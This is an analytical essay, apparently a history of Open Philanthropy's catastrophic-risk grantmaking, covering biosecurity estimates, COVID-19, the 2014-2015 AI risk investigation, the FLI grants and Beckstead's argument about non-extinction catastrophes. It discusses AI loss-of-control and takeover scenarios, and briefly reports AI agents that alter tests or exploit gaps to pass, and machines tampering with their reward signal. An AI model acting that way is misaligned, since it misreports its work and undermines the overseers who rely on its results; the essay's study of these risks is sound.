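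David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that Snyder-Beattie and others have overstated the danger. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), he examined a much higher estimate by Toby Ord, who had written with Snyder-Beattie about natural extinction. Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic would destroy humanity's long-term prospects by 2100 at 1 in 30, and the chance for natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. Thorstad went through Ord's arguments one at a time and concluded that none supported the numbers.

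Ord himself agreed that the fossil record is strong evidence against a high risk of extinction from natural disease, and that civilisation recovered from plagues that killed a quarter to a half of the people in some regions. Thorstad knew of only one mammal species that disease had certainly wiped out, a rat on Christmas Island. On laboratory accidents, he cited a roughly thousand-page study of risky virus research. The US government commissioned the study in 2014, the year Lipsitch called for one, and the worst case it modelled was 80 million deaths.

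Ord cited the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad replied that, according to a leading expert, the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord also argued that as the technology spreads, the people who can use it are more likely to include someone who wants to kill everyone. Thorstad answered that this explains why someone might try but gives no reason to think they could succeed.

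Thorstad wrote that nobody thinks 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include even one existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, a reader, replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might be far deadlier.

Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical is also open to question. The post's evidence is mainly a study of synthetic biology, a paper on amateur science and the expert's view of the Soviet programme. That programme's failures by the 1980s are weak evidence of what people could build in the 2080s. A 2015 survey by Inglesby's center, which Open Philanthropy cited when it made the $16 million grant, found that experts disagreed considerably even about how likely any bioterrorist attack was. But these objections do not supply the missing argument for 1 in 30. "Indeterminate", Inglesby's word, seems to describe the evidence better than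 either a high figure or a confident low one.

How much this matters depends on what a funder is trying to prevent. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 30 chance of killing everyone means about 270 million expected deaths. If the chance is a thousand times smaller, that falls to about 270,000 over the rest of the century, and the case for biosecurity then depends on the value of future generations or the harm from pandemics that leave survivors. Open Philanthropy's 2015 ranking referred to massive disruption to civilisation, which does not require extinction, so the staff could have accepted most of Thorstad's argument and still ranked biosecurity highly.

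Advances in AI have started a similar argument about how easily someone could make a biological weapon. In 2013 Inglesby thought that many biomedical scientists could make one. But biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera, for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, that such weapons are difficult to make, and Olvera concluded that near-term AI may change this less than people expect. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributed the continuing disagreement partly to a lack of evidence, since nobody has yet carried out an attack on the scale the warnings describe.

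### COVID-19 as a test

COVID-19 appeared within months of the 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins. According to *For the Good of the Globe*, it was associated with about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021. No other risk Open Philanthropy had examined caused a comparable disaster in those years, which supports the staff's 2014 guess that pandemics were the largest current threat. COVID-19 supports the choice of biosecurity whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, because Open Philanthropy had counted accidents as part of the field. Michael Osterholm, one of the four experts the staff first consulted, had told them that the potential global effects would be largely the same.

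But the prediction was not bold, because Lipsitch had counted four flu pandemics in the previous hundred years, which made another pandemic within a decade or two quite likely. COVID-19 was also not a global catastrophe in the sense Open Philanthropy had used, since it has not clearly changed humanity's long-term path. Excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were about 0.2% of the world's population, while the 1918 flu killed around 3%.

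The COVID-19 pandemic strengthened the claim that governments had left a lot undone. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) called the world "woefully unprepared" in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard used the pandemic as a stress test to diagnose failures in biological monitoring. Inglesby had described these kinds of weakness in 2013.

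Open Philanthropy had also been paying people to correct these weaknesses. By the end of 2019 it had committed about $39 million to the Johns Hopkins center, much of it for general preparedness. The poor response to COVID-19 suggests that influencing public budgets was harder than it looked from the calculations made in 2015. It does not show that the money was wasted, because the total was less than 1% of what the US government had spent on civilian biosecurity in 2012 alone, and nobody can observe how the same governments would have responded without the center's advice.

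People on both sides of the dispute about extinction found support in the COVID-19 pandemic. Thorstad noted that without simple public health measures, Wuhan and the surrounding province might have had 67 times as many cases by late February 2020. Thorstad also described COVID-19 as the first global pandemic that people ended by developing a vaccine while the disease was still spreading. Yassif and her co-authors called COVID-19 a warning shot and thought the next event could be substantially worse. These views are compatible, because surviving a virus that killed well under 5% of the people it infected is limited evidence that the world could survive one as deadly as H5N1 that spread as easily as seasonal flu.

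### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The programme has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. That averages about $24 million a year since 2015, within the $5 million to $30 million range that staff had once set for a major cause. Spending is now rising quickly, and in an April 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving said it expected to give more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. For comparison, it directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025.

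The emphasis has moved towards engineered threats. Coefficient Giving gave AI as one reason to spend faster on biosecurity, even though the two causes compete for the same money. It thought AI could help people with bad intentions develop new biological weapons, and that capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways. It also worried that well-meaning scientists might create mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

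In 2015 the staff foresaw a danger that work on ordinary pandemics would crowd out work on engineered ones. With the change of emphasis, the danger is now the reverse. But the programme still funds work that would help against both, including cheap respirators for essential workers, far-UVC light to disinfect shared rooms, and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Lipsitch had recommended investing in pathogen sequencing in 2014, though mainly to understand how outbreaks spread.

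The programme's staff also now propose more projects themselves. In 2014 they asked experts what a donor could do and received rather general answers. Kaufman (2026), in *Transcript*, described how Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley, who then ran a vaccine start-up, later published a list of projects that could reduce catastrophic biological risks. The first was a centre for detecting outbreaks early. Kaufman read the list and now leads SecureBio Detection, which runs a system of this kind, but warned that the story sounds neater in hindsight than it was. SecureBio received $3.43 million for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, according to Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*.

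Some other foundations now fund biosecurity. In October 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million for research on how well AI systems' test scores reflect what they can do in a real biology laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). A month earlier, Brown Pandemic Center's *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (2026) announced the new fellows of a programme to reduce biological threats. Hewlett's grant is less than a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend in 2026. If other private grants are similar in size, biosecurity now depends on one large funder even more than nuclear security depended on the MacArthur Foundation before it left that field.

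## How was AI investigated, and what changed between 2014 and 2015?

Open Philanthropy began a shallow investigation of AI in January 2014. Its staff already knew the main argument, that people may one day build machines far more capable than themselves and fail to keep control of them. They had discussed it for several years with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Grace worked. GiveWell later explained that the staff first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had hardly responded to the argument, rather than how bad the danger was.

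Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007. He felt unqualified to judge it, so he looked at who else believed it and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He took this to mean that experts knew of strong objections but were not bothering to state them, which was one of his reasons for criticising MIRI at length in 2012. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that he began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked on machine learning, in which programs learn from data. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

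### Three computer scientists

The staff published notes of three conversations with senior computer scientists in early 2014. Berger led the conversations, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who advised the funder, joined the first two.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). He worried more about computer viruses, because criminals have a reason to improve them, while few researchers have any reason to build an AI that threatens society. He could imagine an accident in the very long run. His own language-learning program read text passively, but researchers wanted such systems to do more, perhaps by sending emails, and people might eventually stop understanding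 why the systems acted as they did. He thought it would make sense to consider these questions "at least a little bit", and knew of little focused discussion of them.

Nine days later Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, told Berger that the risks needed attention now. He said that progress had sped up and that a company could earn billions of dollars from a small improvement in an algorithm. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists his explanations for his colleagues' silence. His colleagues associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials. Some took any warning as an attack on their field. Most were busy with more immediate problems, and no international body set guidelines for them all.

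None of these is an objection to the argument itself. But Russell already accepted the argument and sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and people who hold a view tend to attribute other people's indifference to their motives. More usefully, he said that nobody had a technical framework for studying the problem. He suggested bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two to create one. He expected them to need a few years to publish it and get some results, after which government science agencies might fund more work.

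Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, whom Berger interviewed in April, saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in an accelerating chain reaction, as many writers assumed, though he did not rule it out. Most learning programs could not run indefinitely, because they ran out of memory. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) gives the example of CALO, a military-funded assistant that filled its disks in about a week. Dietterich also doubted that anyone would earn much by building a machine to do what people already do well. Still, he said he would be happy to see a foundation pay for meetings on AI safety, and he thought research grants would attract academics to the subject.

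Berger had therefore heard one reason not to worry yet and one reason to doubt a particular route to disaster. The second was weak evidence about the distant future because it relied on the limited disk space of computers at the time. Nobody had pointed him to a careful study that examined the danger and dismissed it. The closest was a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in 2008 and 2009. According to Russell, its main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to matter yet. Dietterich, a member of the panel, said it produced few concrete results.

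### Should a funder defer to the experts?

In June 2014, Open Philanthropy's staff said publicly that they disagreed about what to do next. Berger wrote that most academic AI researchers seemed not to see a substantial risk in the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents (programs that pursue goals on their own). He was inclined to defer to them, but hesitated because he had not seen credible AI researchers publish a rigorous assessment that supported their lack of concern. He thought a funder could usefully pay for one, even if it concluded that the researchers were right. Many researchers did want work on accidents and AI-enabled crime, but Berger did not count those as global catastrophic risks. If Open Philanthropy took up AI, he expected it to spend less there than on biosecurity or geoengineering.

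Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he found AI considerably more promising. He agreed that there were reasons, including the weight of expert opinion, to think that little preparatory work was worth doing yet. But he thought the stakes justified the work even if it was relatively unlikely to make a difference. Researchers might be inactive because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or they might be neglecting something that could help. He guessed that they were neglecting it, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

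An invented example shows how his argument works. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill a tenth of the world's 7 billion people, and a research programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing this. On average, the programme would save 700 million × 0.01 × 0.001 = 7,000 lives. The best conventional charities would need about $25 million to save that many people, at Newberry's figure of $3,500 per life. If the programme costs less than that, it is the better purchase, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing. But if its chance of success is 1 in a million, it would save only seven lives on average.

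The argument therefore depends on whether the odds are merely low or close to zero. Karnofsky had already rejected the idea that an important goal is worth pursuing even if the chance of success is infinitesimal, so he needed some reason to think research could work. The assessment Berger wanted might have provided one. Both wanted mainstream computer scientists to look at the problem, and they differed mainly over how much to do before the scientists reported back.

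### From Puerto Rico to a grant

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out, thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. He was surprised when it drew a great deal of praise and Russell agreed with its central worry about machines' goals. Karnofsky's friends in the field also gave him the impression that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. This evidence was second-hand, but it counted directly against his old explanation for the researchers' silence, which was that they had considered the arguments and rejected them.

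The staff then learned that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston, was planning a conference on the subject, and they paused their investigation to wait for it. The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, without journalists, so that people could speak freely. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on law, the economy and when people might create human-level AI. Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, were among the speakers at another session, on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. All three of Berger's interviewees took part, and Lempel and Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy.

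The conference could show whether respected researchers would take the subject seriously when asked, but not what the average AI researcher thought. FLI had invited the guests, and some of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI. Open Philanthropy later judged that many prominent people who had not shown an interest before seemed more concerned after attending.

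An open letter followed within days and had more than 70 signers by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Russell, Mitchell and Dietterich signed, as did the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Superintelligence and loss of control appear only in a longer document attached to the letter, in a passage that also quotes the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

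On 15 January Musk announced a gift of $10 million to FLI for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as agreeing with the leading researchers who were "saying that AI safety is important". FLI invited proposals, and by the end of March it had received about 300, requesting about $100 million in total. Max Tegmark, a physicist who led FLI, called the response overwhelming in *AI grant results* (2015). FLI had only about $6 million of Musk's money to give out in this round.

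In its March 2015 update, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Because of the letter, the staff thought it fairly clear that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and believed useful research could begin. But Musk's gift had made the field more crowded, and the staff no longer knew how much room was left for another donor.

They found out by helping to run the competition. Lempel read the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei, a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu who advised the funder and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising projects. According to Open Philanthropy, they told FLI around May to expect at least $1 million, joined the final panel meeting in June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to support every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. The money also solved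 a practical problem, since FLI had to spend Musk's gift in equal parts over three years, which made it hard to use the whole budget if any projects were shorter. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams on 1 July.

### How people might lose control

In their August write-up, the staff took much of the case about loss of control from Bostrom. He argued that a machine might quickly go from human-level ability to far greater ability, and so gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He also argued that high intelligence would not guarantee good values, because a very capable machine could have almost any goal, even calculating the digits of pi. Almost any goal would give the machine reasons to acquire resources and remove threats. People might be a threat to it, and they depend on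 resources it could use.

GiveWell repeated two of Bostrom's deliberately simple illustrations. In one, an AI running a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. In the other, an AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the Solar System into computing hardware. The staff thought these particular events unlikely, but used the examples to show that a machine could fully understand what people wanted and still do harm by pursuing its exact goal.

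The staff quoted Russell's mathematical description of the problem. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. For example, if a factory controller's objective counts only output, and every dollar saved on filters buys slightly more output, the controller will spend nothing on filters because its objective doesn't include keeping the river clean.

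The staff added that humans dominate other species, probably because of intelligence, and evolved from less capable ancestors in a relatively short time, so a fairly small advantage in intelligence may have very large effects. They also pointed out that engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because it has to do only a few things, but nobody knew how to do the same for a machine that acts in many different situations. Steinhardt thought values were harder to teach than facts, because a machine with false beliefs will make wrong predictions and may detect the error, but it may never encounter evidence that its values are wrong.

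These arguments show how a disaster could happen, and the staff claimed little more than that. They called their comparison with human evolution an impression and said they had not documented its factual claims. They gave no probability for any step, although Bostrom's conclusion depends on several steps all being true.

### What governments might do with AI

The write-up also covered deliberate misuse, which the staff thought might be as important as loss of control. A government could use machine learning to search its surveillance data. An advanced system could help plan or even run military operations, and even the expectation that a rival state would acquire one might upset nuclear deterrence. Amodei suggested that this could be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not concentrated on it.

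Much of this part came from conversations with Amodei, who also reviewed the text. The staff's other advisers disagreed about how hard AI would be to control. Steinhardt thought it would be very hard to control who had AI because, unlike nuclear weapons, it does not need any particular raw material. Russell had told Berger that advanced AI would be much easier to police than engineered diseases, because building it would take considerable infrastructure and expertise. The staff did not try to settle this, but listed the relative size of the two dangers among their questions for further investigation.

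They were equally open about their uncertainty over loss of control. It would require an AI with very broad abilities that also worked as an agent, choosing actions by predicting and scoring their results. Narrower tools might come first and change the world so much that the risks would look quite different. A machine with a bad goal might tamper with its own reward signal and do nothing worse. Progress from below human level to far above it might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching a strong player to playing better than any human.

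### Could early work help?

The staff gave three reasons for thinking research could begin in 2015. Very few researchers worked on these problems full time, and hardly any of those were experts in machine learning. Many machine learning researchers had now called for more work, and FLI had received far more applications than it could fund. Finally, the staff, Amodei and Steinhardt found it intuitively plausible that success on some topics would reduce the danger. These topics included programs that learn what people value, programs that detect when they are likely to be wrong, and ways to make a program's decisions easier to understand.

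The third reason matters most, because the others show only that the field was small and that people wanted to join it. It is also the least well supported. The staff acknowledged a strong argument against it. If the danger was decades away, later researchers who could see it more clearly might make the early work redundant. Karnofsky had raised almost the same doubt about geoengineering.

The staff replied that the danger might come sooner, and that a research field takes years to mature. In August 2015 they were also looking for problems that needed an early start. Open Philanthropy (2015) published a conversation with Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about whether any computer security research might take decades but matter only once AI was much more capable. Some work would be useful in any case, because surveillance, autonomous weapons and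 unemployment were already problems. The staff did not want to campaign for regulation, which they considered premature.

The competition gave the staff some evidence about what early grants could do. A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy reported that the 37 teams had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The staff thought their own contribution to these results was probably small, since the competition would have gone ahead without them. About eight of the 37 projects had fallen below the line for funding before Open Philanthropy offered its grant. Six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the exercise had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

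The staff had also become more worried that some academics would describe work they were already doing as safety research. The 300 applications may therefore reflect demand for grants as much as concern about AI. But the competition seemed to influence larger funders. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals.

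### Do weak rebuttals show that the danger is real?

The staff searched for good arguments against preparing for these risks and found none convincing. They thought the best sample of these arguments was a discussion of *Superintelligence* on the website Edge. They agreed with Russell that many of the critics had attacked weak arguments, such as the idea that machines would become conscious and evil, and had ignored the problem of badly specified goals. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to believe there were strong unstated objections.

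Finding no strong objections is reasonable evidence that there were none, but how strong depends on how good the search was. Suppose the staff began with even odds that experts had a strong objection, and that their search had an 80% chance of finding it if it existed. Finding nothing would then reduce the probability to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the search had only a 30% chance of success, the probability would fall only to about 41%. The staff had looked widely, but they relied on Amodei and Steinhardt for help judging technical questions, and both already favoured the research.

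They may also have given too little weight to the objection that people might build advanced AI as a tool that gives answers and leaves the decisions to its users. Karnofsky had long argued this, but he came to think it less important because, he wrote, he had not seen AI researchers make this kind of argument in response to Bostrom. But Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had signed the open letter, made a closely related one. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted him in May as saying that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". Dietterich had told Berger a year earlier that autonomy has less benefit when a decision does not have to be fast. Companies have since built agents anyway, which counts heavily against relying on the distinction between tools and agents, but the staff could not have known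 that in 2015.

Even a perfect search could only have removed objections to the case for the danger. It would not have added to that case, which was still the set of possibilities that Bostrom and the staff had described.

### What did the signatures mean?

The staff were unsure whether the people who signed the open letter meant to endorse research on loss of control, but argued that it hardly mattered. If the signers did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. Otherwise, signing without a disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question, which the staff also took as "a reason to err on the side of being concerned".

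This looks like a mistake as a claim about the size of the risk. Before the staff know what the signers meant, their estimate should be an average of the estimates they would hold in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. An average cannot be lower than all the numbers in it, so if endorsement would raise the estimate, a lack of endorsement must lower it at least a little.

The reasoning could still hold if the staff had ruled out another possibility, that some signers had thought about loss of control, judged it remote and signed because they wanted research anyway. Finding many such signers would have been reassuring. If there were none, both remaining explanations could justify more concern than before.

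But the staff had already interviewed Mitchell, who fit this description. He had told Berger that advanced AI would not be a significant concern for decades but deserved a little thought, and he signed the letter the following January. About two weeks after the letter, two other signers, Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, publicly discussed the fear of superintelligent machines in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel, and Dietterich was by then the association's president.

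In October 2015, too late for the write-up, the two of them explained their position more fully in *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They wrote that an intelligence explosion conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning, though nobody had studied the possibility in depth. They still wanted their colleagues to investigate every way people might lose control of machines, even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They thought nearer problems, such as software errors and cyberattacks, were more important.

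The staff's inference is much more convincing as a claim about the value of preparing. If the people best placed to study a danger have not studied it, their lack of alarm is not very reassuring, and a donor who pays for the first serious study may learn a lot. Berger had proposed something similar in June 2014. This argument justified Open Philanthropy's grant without showing that the danger was large, and several of the signers would have accepted it in that limited form.

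### The forecasts after eleven years

The staff wrote in August 2015 that the largest risks were "probably still at least couple of decades away", which means 2035 or later. They added that some risks might arrive sooner, and cited a survey that Bostrom had helped to run. Many researchers surveyed gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" within ten years. The staff had not vetted these answers and were unsure how much weight to put on them.

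Other forecasts from the time varied widely. Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. In 2016 Etzioni asked AAAI Fellows when they expected superintelligence, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Karnofsky changed his mind about timing during 2015. According to Open Philanthropy, a post he wrote in 2016 replaced the write-up's views and argued that there was a more than 10% chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would dramatically alter the course of civilisation, by 2036.

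| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Mitchell | Probably no significant concern for 20 to 40 years | GiveWell |
| 2014 | Many researchers in Bostrom's survey | 10% chance within 10 years of machines that can do most professions | GiveWell |
| January 2015 | Most AI researchers at Puerto Rico | Human-level AI before 2060 | Futurism |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy's staff | Largest risks probably at least a couple of decades away | GiveWell |
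| 2016 | 80 AAAI Fellows | Superintelligence within 10 years, 0%; in 10 to 25 years, 7.5%; later, 67.5%; never, 25% | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | Karnofsky | More than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Open Philanthropy |

Machines could not do most human professions by 2025. That does not make the survey answers wrong, because an event with a 10% chance usually does not happen. But progress since then has been very fast. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Programming is only one profession, and many others involve physical work, so this ability alone does not make them the machines that the survey described.

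Nobody can yet say whether the staff were right about the largest risks, since 2035 is nine years away and no AI catastrophe has happened. But milder versions of the problems in the write-up have already appeared. For example, when developers reward AI agents for code that passes a set of tests, the agents sometimes alter the tests or exploit gaps in them instead of writing code that works. Like Russell's system, these agents pursue the exact objective they were given rather than what people wanted.

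Even if superintelligence was far off, that was not a good reason to do nothing about its risks. Etzioni treated his survey as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, because most of them placed it more than 25 years away. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Russell had given that answer himself and was still worried. Open Philanthropy's staff had used the same reasoning to argue for starting early.

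If AI had developed slowly, later researchers might well have made the 2015 grants redundant. Faster progress made an early start more valuable but left less time to correct a poor choice of topics. The staff noticed at the time that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, perhaps because FLI had encouraged small budgets. They also noticed that the winning projects included relatively little on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models.

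## Did a catastrophe have to threaten extinction to count?

Open Philanthropy wanted to prevent disasters that could kill hundreds of millions of people as well as those that could kill everyone. If it had counted only extinction, AI would have outranked nearly every other risk, because a pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while a hostile AI might seek out and kill them. Because it also counted lesser catastrophes, pandemics and nuclear war remained possible priorities.

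Beckstead (2015) explained the reasoning in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2015, the same month as the write-up on AI. He presented the argument as his own, but wrote that several colleagues broadly shared it, that it had informed their work, and that they might substantially change their approach if they changed their minds about it.

He defined a Level 1 event as a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a Level 2 event as one that ends in human extinction. He avoided the term "existential risk", which formally covers anything that would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential, because he wanted to find out whether a Level 1 event would do that.

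### The case for concentrating on extinction

Anyone who wants to minimise deaths has reason to care about Level 1 events. Beckstead addressed people who, like him, thought the very long-term future mattered most. Many of them concluded that a funder should work almost exclusively on preventing extinction. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the EA Forum, traces their reasoning to Derek Parfit. If the survivors eventually rebuild, a disaster that kills 99% of people only modestly reduces the number who will ever live, but extinction prevents all future lives.

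Beckstead associated this view with MIRI and with the Future of Humanity Institute, where he had worked. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who had since become a research analyst at GiveWell. Muehlhauser argued that the human species would survive a nuclear war, an engineered virus, a supervolcano or many asteroid impacts, because people were "smart and adaptable" and some already had underground bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine. He thought a superintelligent machine was different because it "could intelligently seek out and neutralize humans" that it recognised as threats to its goals.

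Beckstead agreed that most disasters would leave survivors, but disagreed about what would happen to them afterwards. According to *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), philosophers had already divided over which catastrophes to prioritize. Parfit and others gave priority to preventing extinction, while Bostrom and others wanted to prevent any catastrophe that would do significant long-term harm. Baum and colleagues thought neither side had studied the possible futures carefully enough to settle the matter.

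### Beckstead's argument

Beckstead's first premise was that Level 1 events are much more likely than Level 2 events for every risk he knew of, except possibly AI. A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without reaching every remote community, and a nuclear war could wreck the global economy without causing a winter that killed everyone. He thought most people who worked only on extinction would accept this premise.

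His second premise was that civilisation might not fully recover from a Level 1 event. He guessed that recovery was "significantly more likely than not", but called the probability highly uncertain and gave no figure.

He concluded that for almost every risk, Level 1 events threaten humanity's long-term potential at least roughly as much as Level 2 events do. Level 1 events are more likely to happen, which offsets the lower chance that each one would ruin the future.

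The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the conclusion depends on recovery. Suppose that over the next century a pandemic has a 10% chance of being a Level 1 event and a 0.1% chance of being a Level 2 event, and that AI has a 1% chance of each. Let *r* be the chance that civilisation never fully recovers from a Level 1 event, and assume that failing to recover is as bad as extinction. The total risk to the long-term future is then:

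chance of a Level 2 event + *r* × chance of a Level 1 event

| Chance of never recovering (*r*) | Total long-term risk from pandemics | Total long-term risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

When *r* is 1%, Level 1 and Level 2 pandemics threaten the future equally, as Beckstead's conclusion says, but AI is about five times as dangerous as pandemics. AI and pandemics become equally dangerous only when *r* reaches 10%. Beckstead's conclusion therefore gives someone who already works on pandemics a good reason to prepare for the less extreme ones, but it may not be enough to show that pandemics are as dangerous as AI. His guess that recovery was more likely than not fits every row of the table.

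The example also gives pandemics extra weight by counting every failure to recover as a total loss. If a civilisation that never fully recovered still achieved nine-tenths of what it otherwise could have, *r* would have to be 100% for pandemics to match AI.

Beckstead mentioned other reasons for working on both kinds of event. Level 1 events might attract broader support and be easier to plan for, and the view that the long-term future matters most might be wrong. He set these reasons aside to show that even someone who held that view should not ignore lesser catastrophes.

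### Why civilisation might not recover

His general reason was that nobody was sure why the past few centuries had brought unprecedented improvements in science, technology, living standards, democracy, tolerance and women's equality. The scholars he consulted disagreed. The historian David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without it no country would have developed computers or antibiotics.

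Past catastrophes provided little evidence. Beckstead estimated that the 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed 5% or less of the world's population. The Black Death killed far more, perhaps 17% to 45%, but it struck before the rapid progress began. He compared humanity to a sapling in the care of someone who knows almost nothing about trees. If the sapling survived losing 40% of its branches, that person could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

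He also described how lasting damage might happen. Innovative science depends on skills that scientists teach one another in person, and it is concentrated in fairly few places. A disaster that hit those places hardest could stall progress for decades or end the scientific culture. During a long stall, another catastrophe might wipe out humanity, or people might use up the accessible fossil fuels before they had replacements. If the scientific culture never returned, people might never settle space.

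Social progress could fail too. Open societies might lose power to authoritarian ones, and a regime with advanced technology might make its rule permanent. Governments might return to frequent wars with deadlier weapons. Beckstead thought a hostile superintelligence would be considerably more likely if less careful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. A pandemic that set back social progress could therefore increase the danger from AI many years later.

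In an EA Forum comment on Beckstead's post, Jim Terry argued that the connection could be more immediate. One catastrophic use of biological weapons might lead another country to develop deadlier ones or to build a military AI. Severe climate change might lead governments to try untested geoengineering. Terry thought this was moderately likely and wondered why Beckstead had not discussed it. If Terry was right, some Level 1 events would turn into Level 2 events, which would strengthen the case for preventing Level 1 events even if survivors usually recover from them.

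### Could a disaster make people safer?

Beckstead had heard three arguments that a Level 1 event might improve humanity's prospects. One was that people would take it as a warning and prepare better for something worse. He replied that such warnings are too specific. People often cite the 1918 flu when they argue for biosecurity, but it did much less to alert anyone to nuclear weapons. Hundreds of millions of deaths would be an enormous loss in exchange for better preparation against one kind of disaster.

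He may even have conceded too much. Yassif and her co-authors still saw weaknesses after COVID-19, which suggests that people may not respond well even to a warning about the same kind of danger, though they might learn more from a deadlier pandemic.

Another argument was that modern progress does more harm than good, so interrupting it might be beneficial. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of a book by Luke Kemp, describes his related argument that most surviving accounts of past collapses come from the rich, who had the most to lose, and that ordinary people may have fared better. But the review also notes that regions that specialised in one crop suffered badly when long-distance trade ended, and far more people depend on such trade now. Beckstead thought progress was clearly good overall and that people could correct many of its faults in far less harmful ways than a catastrophe.

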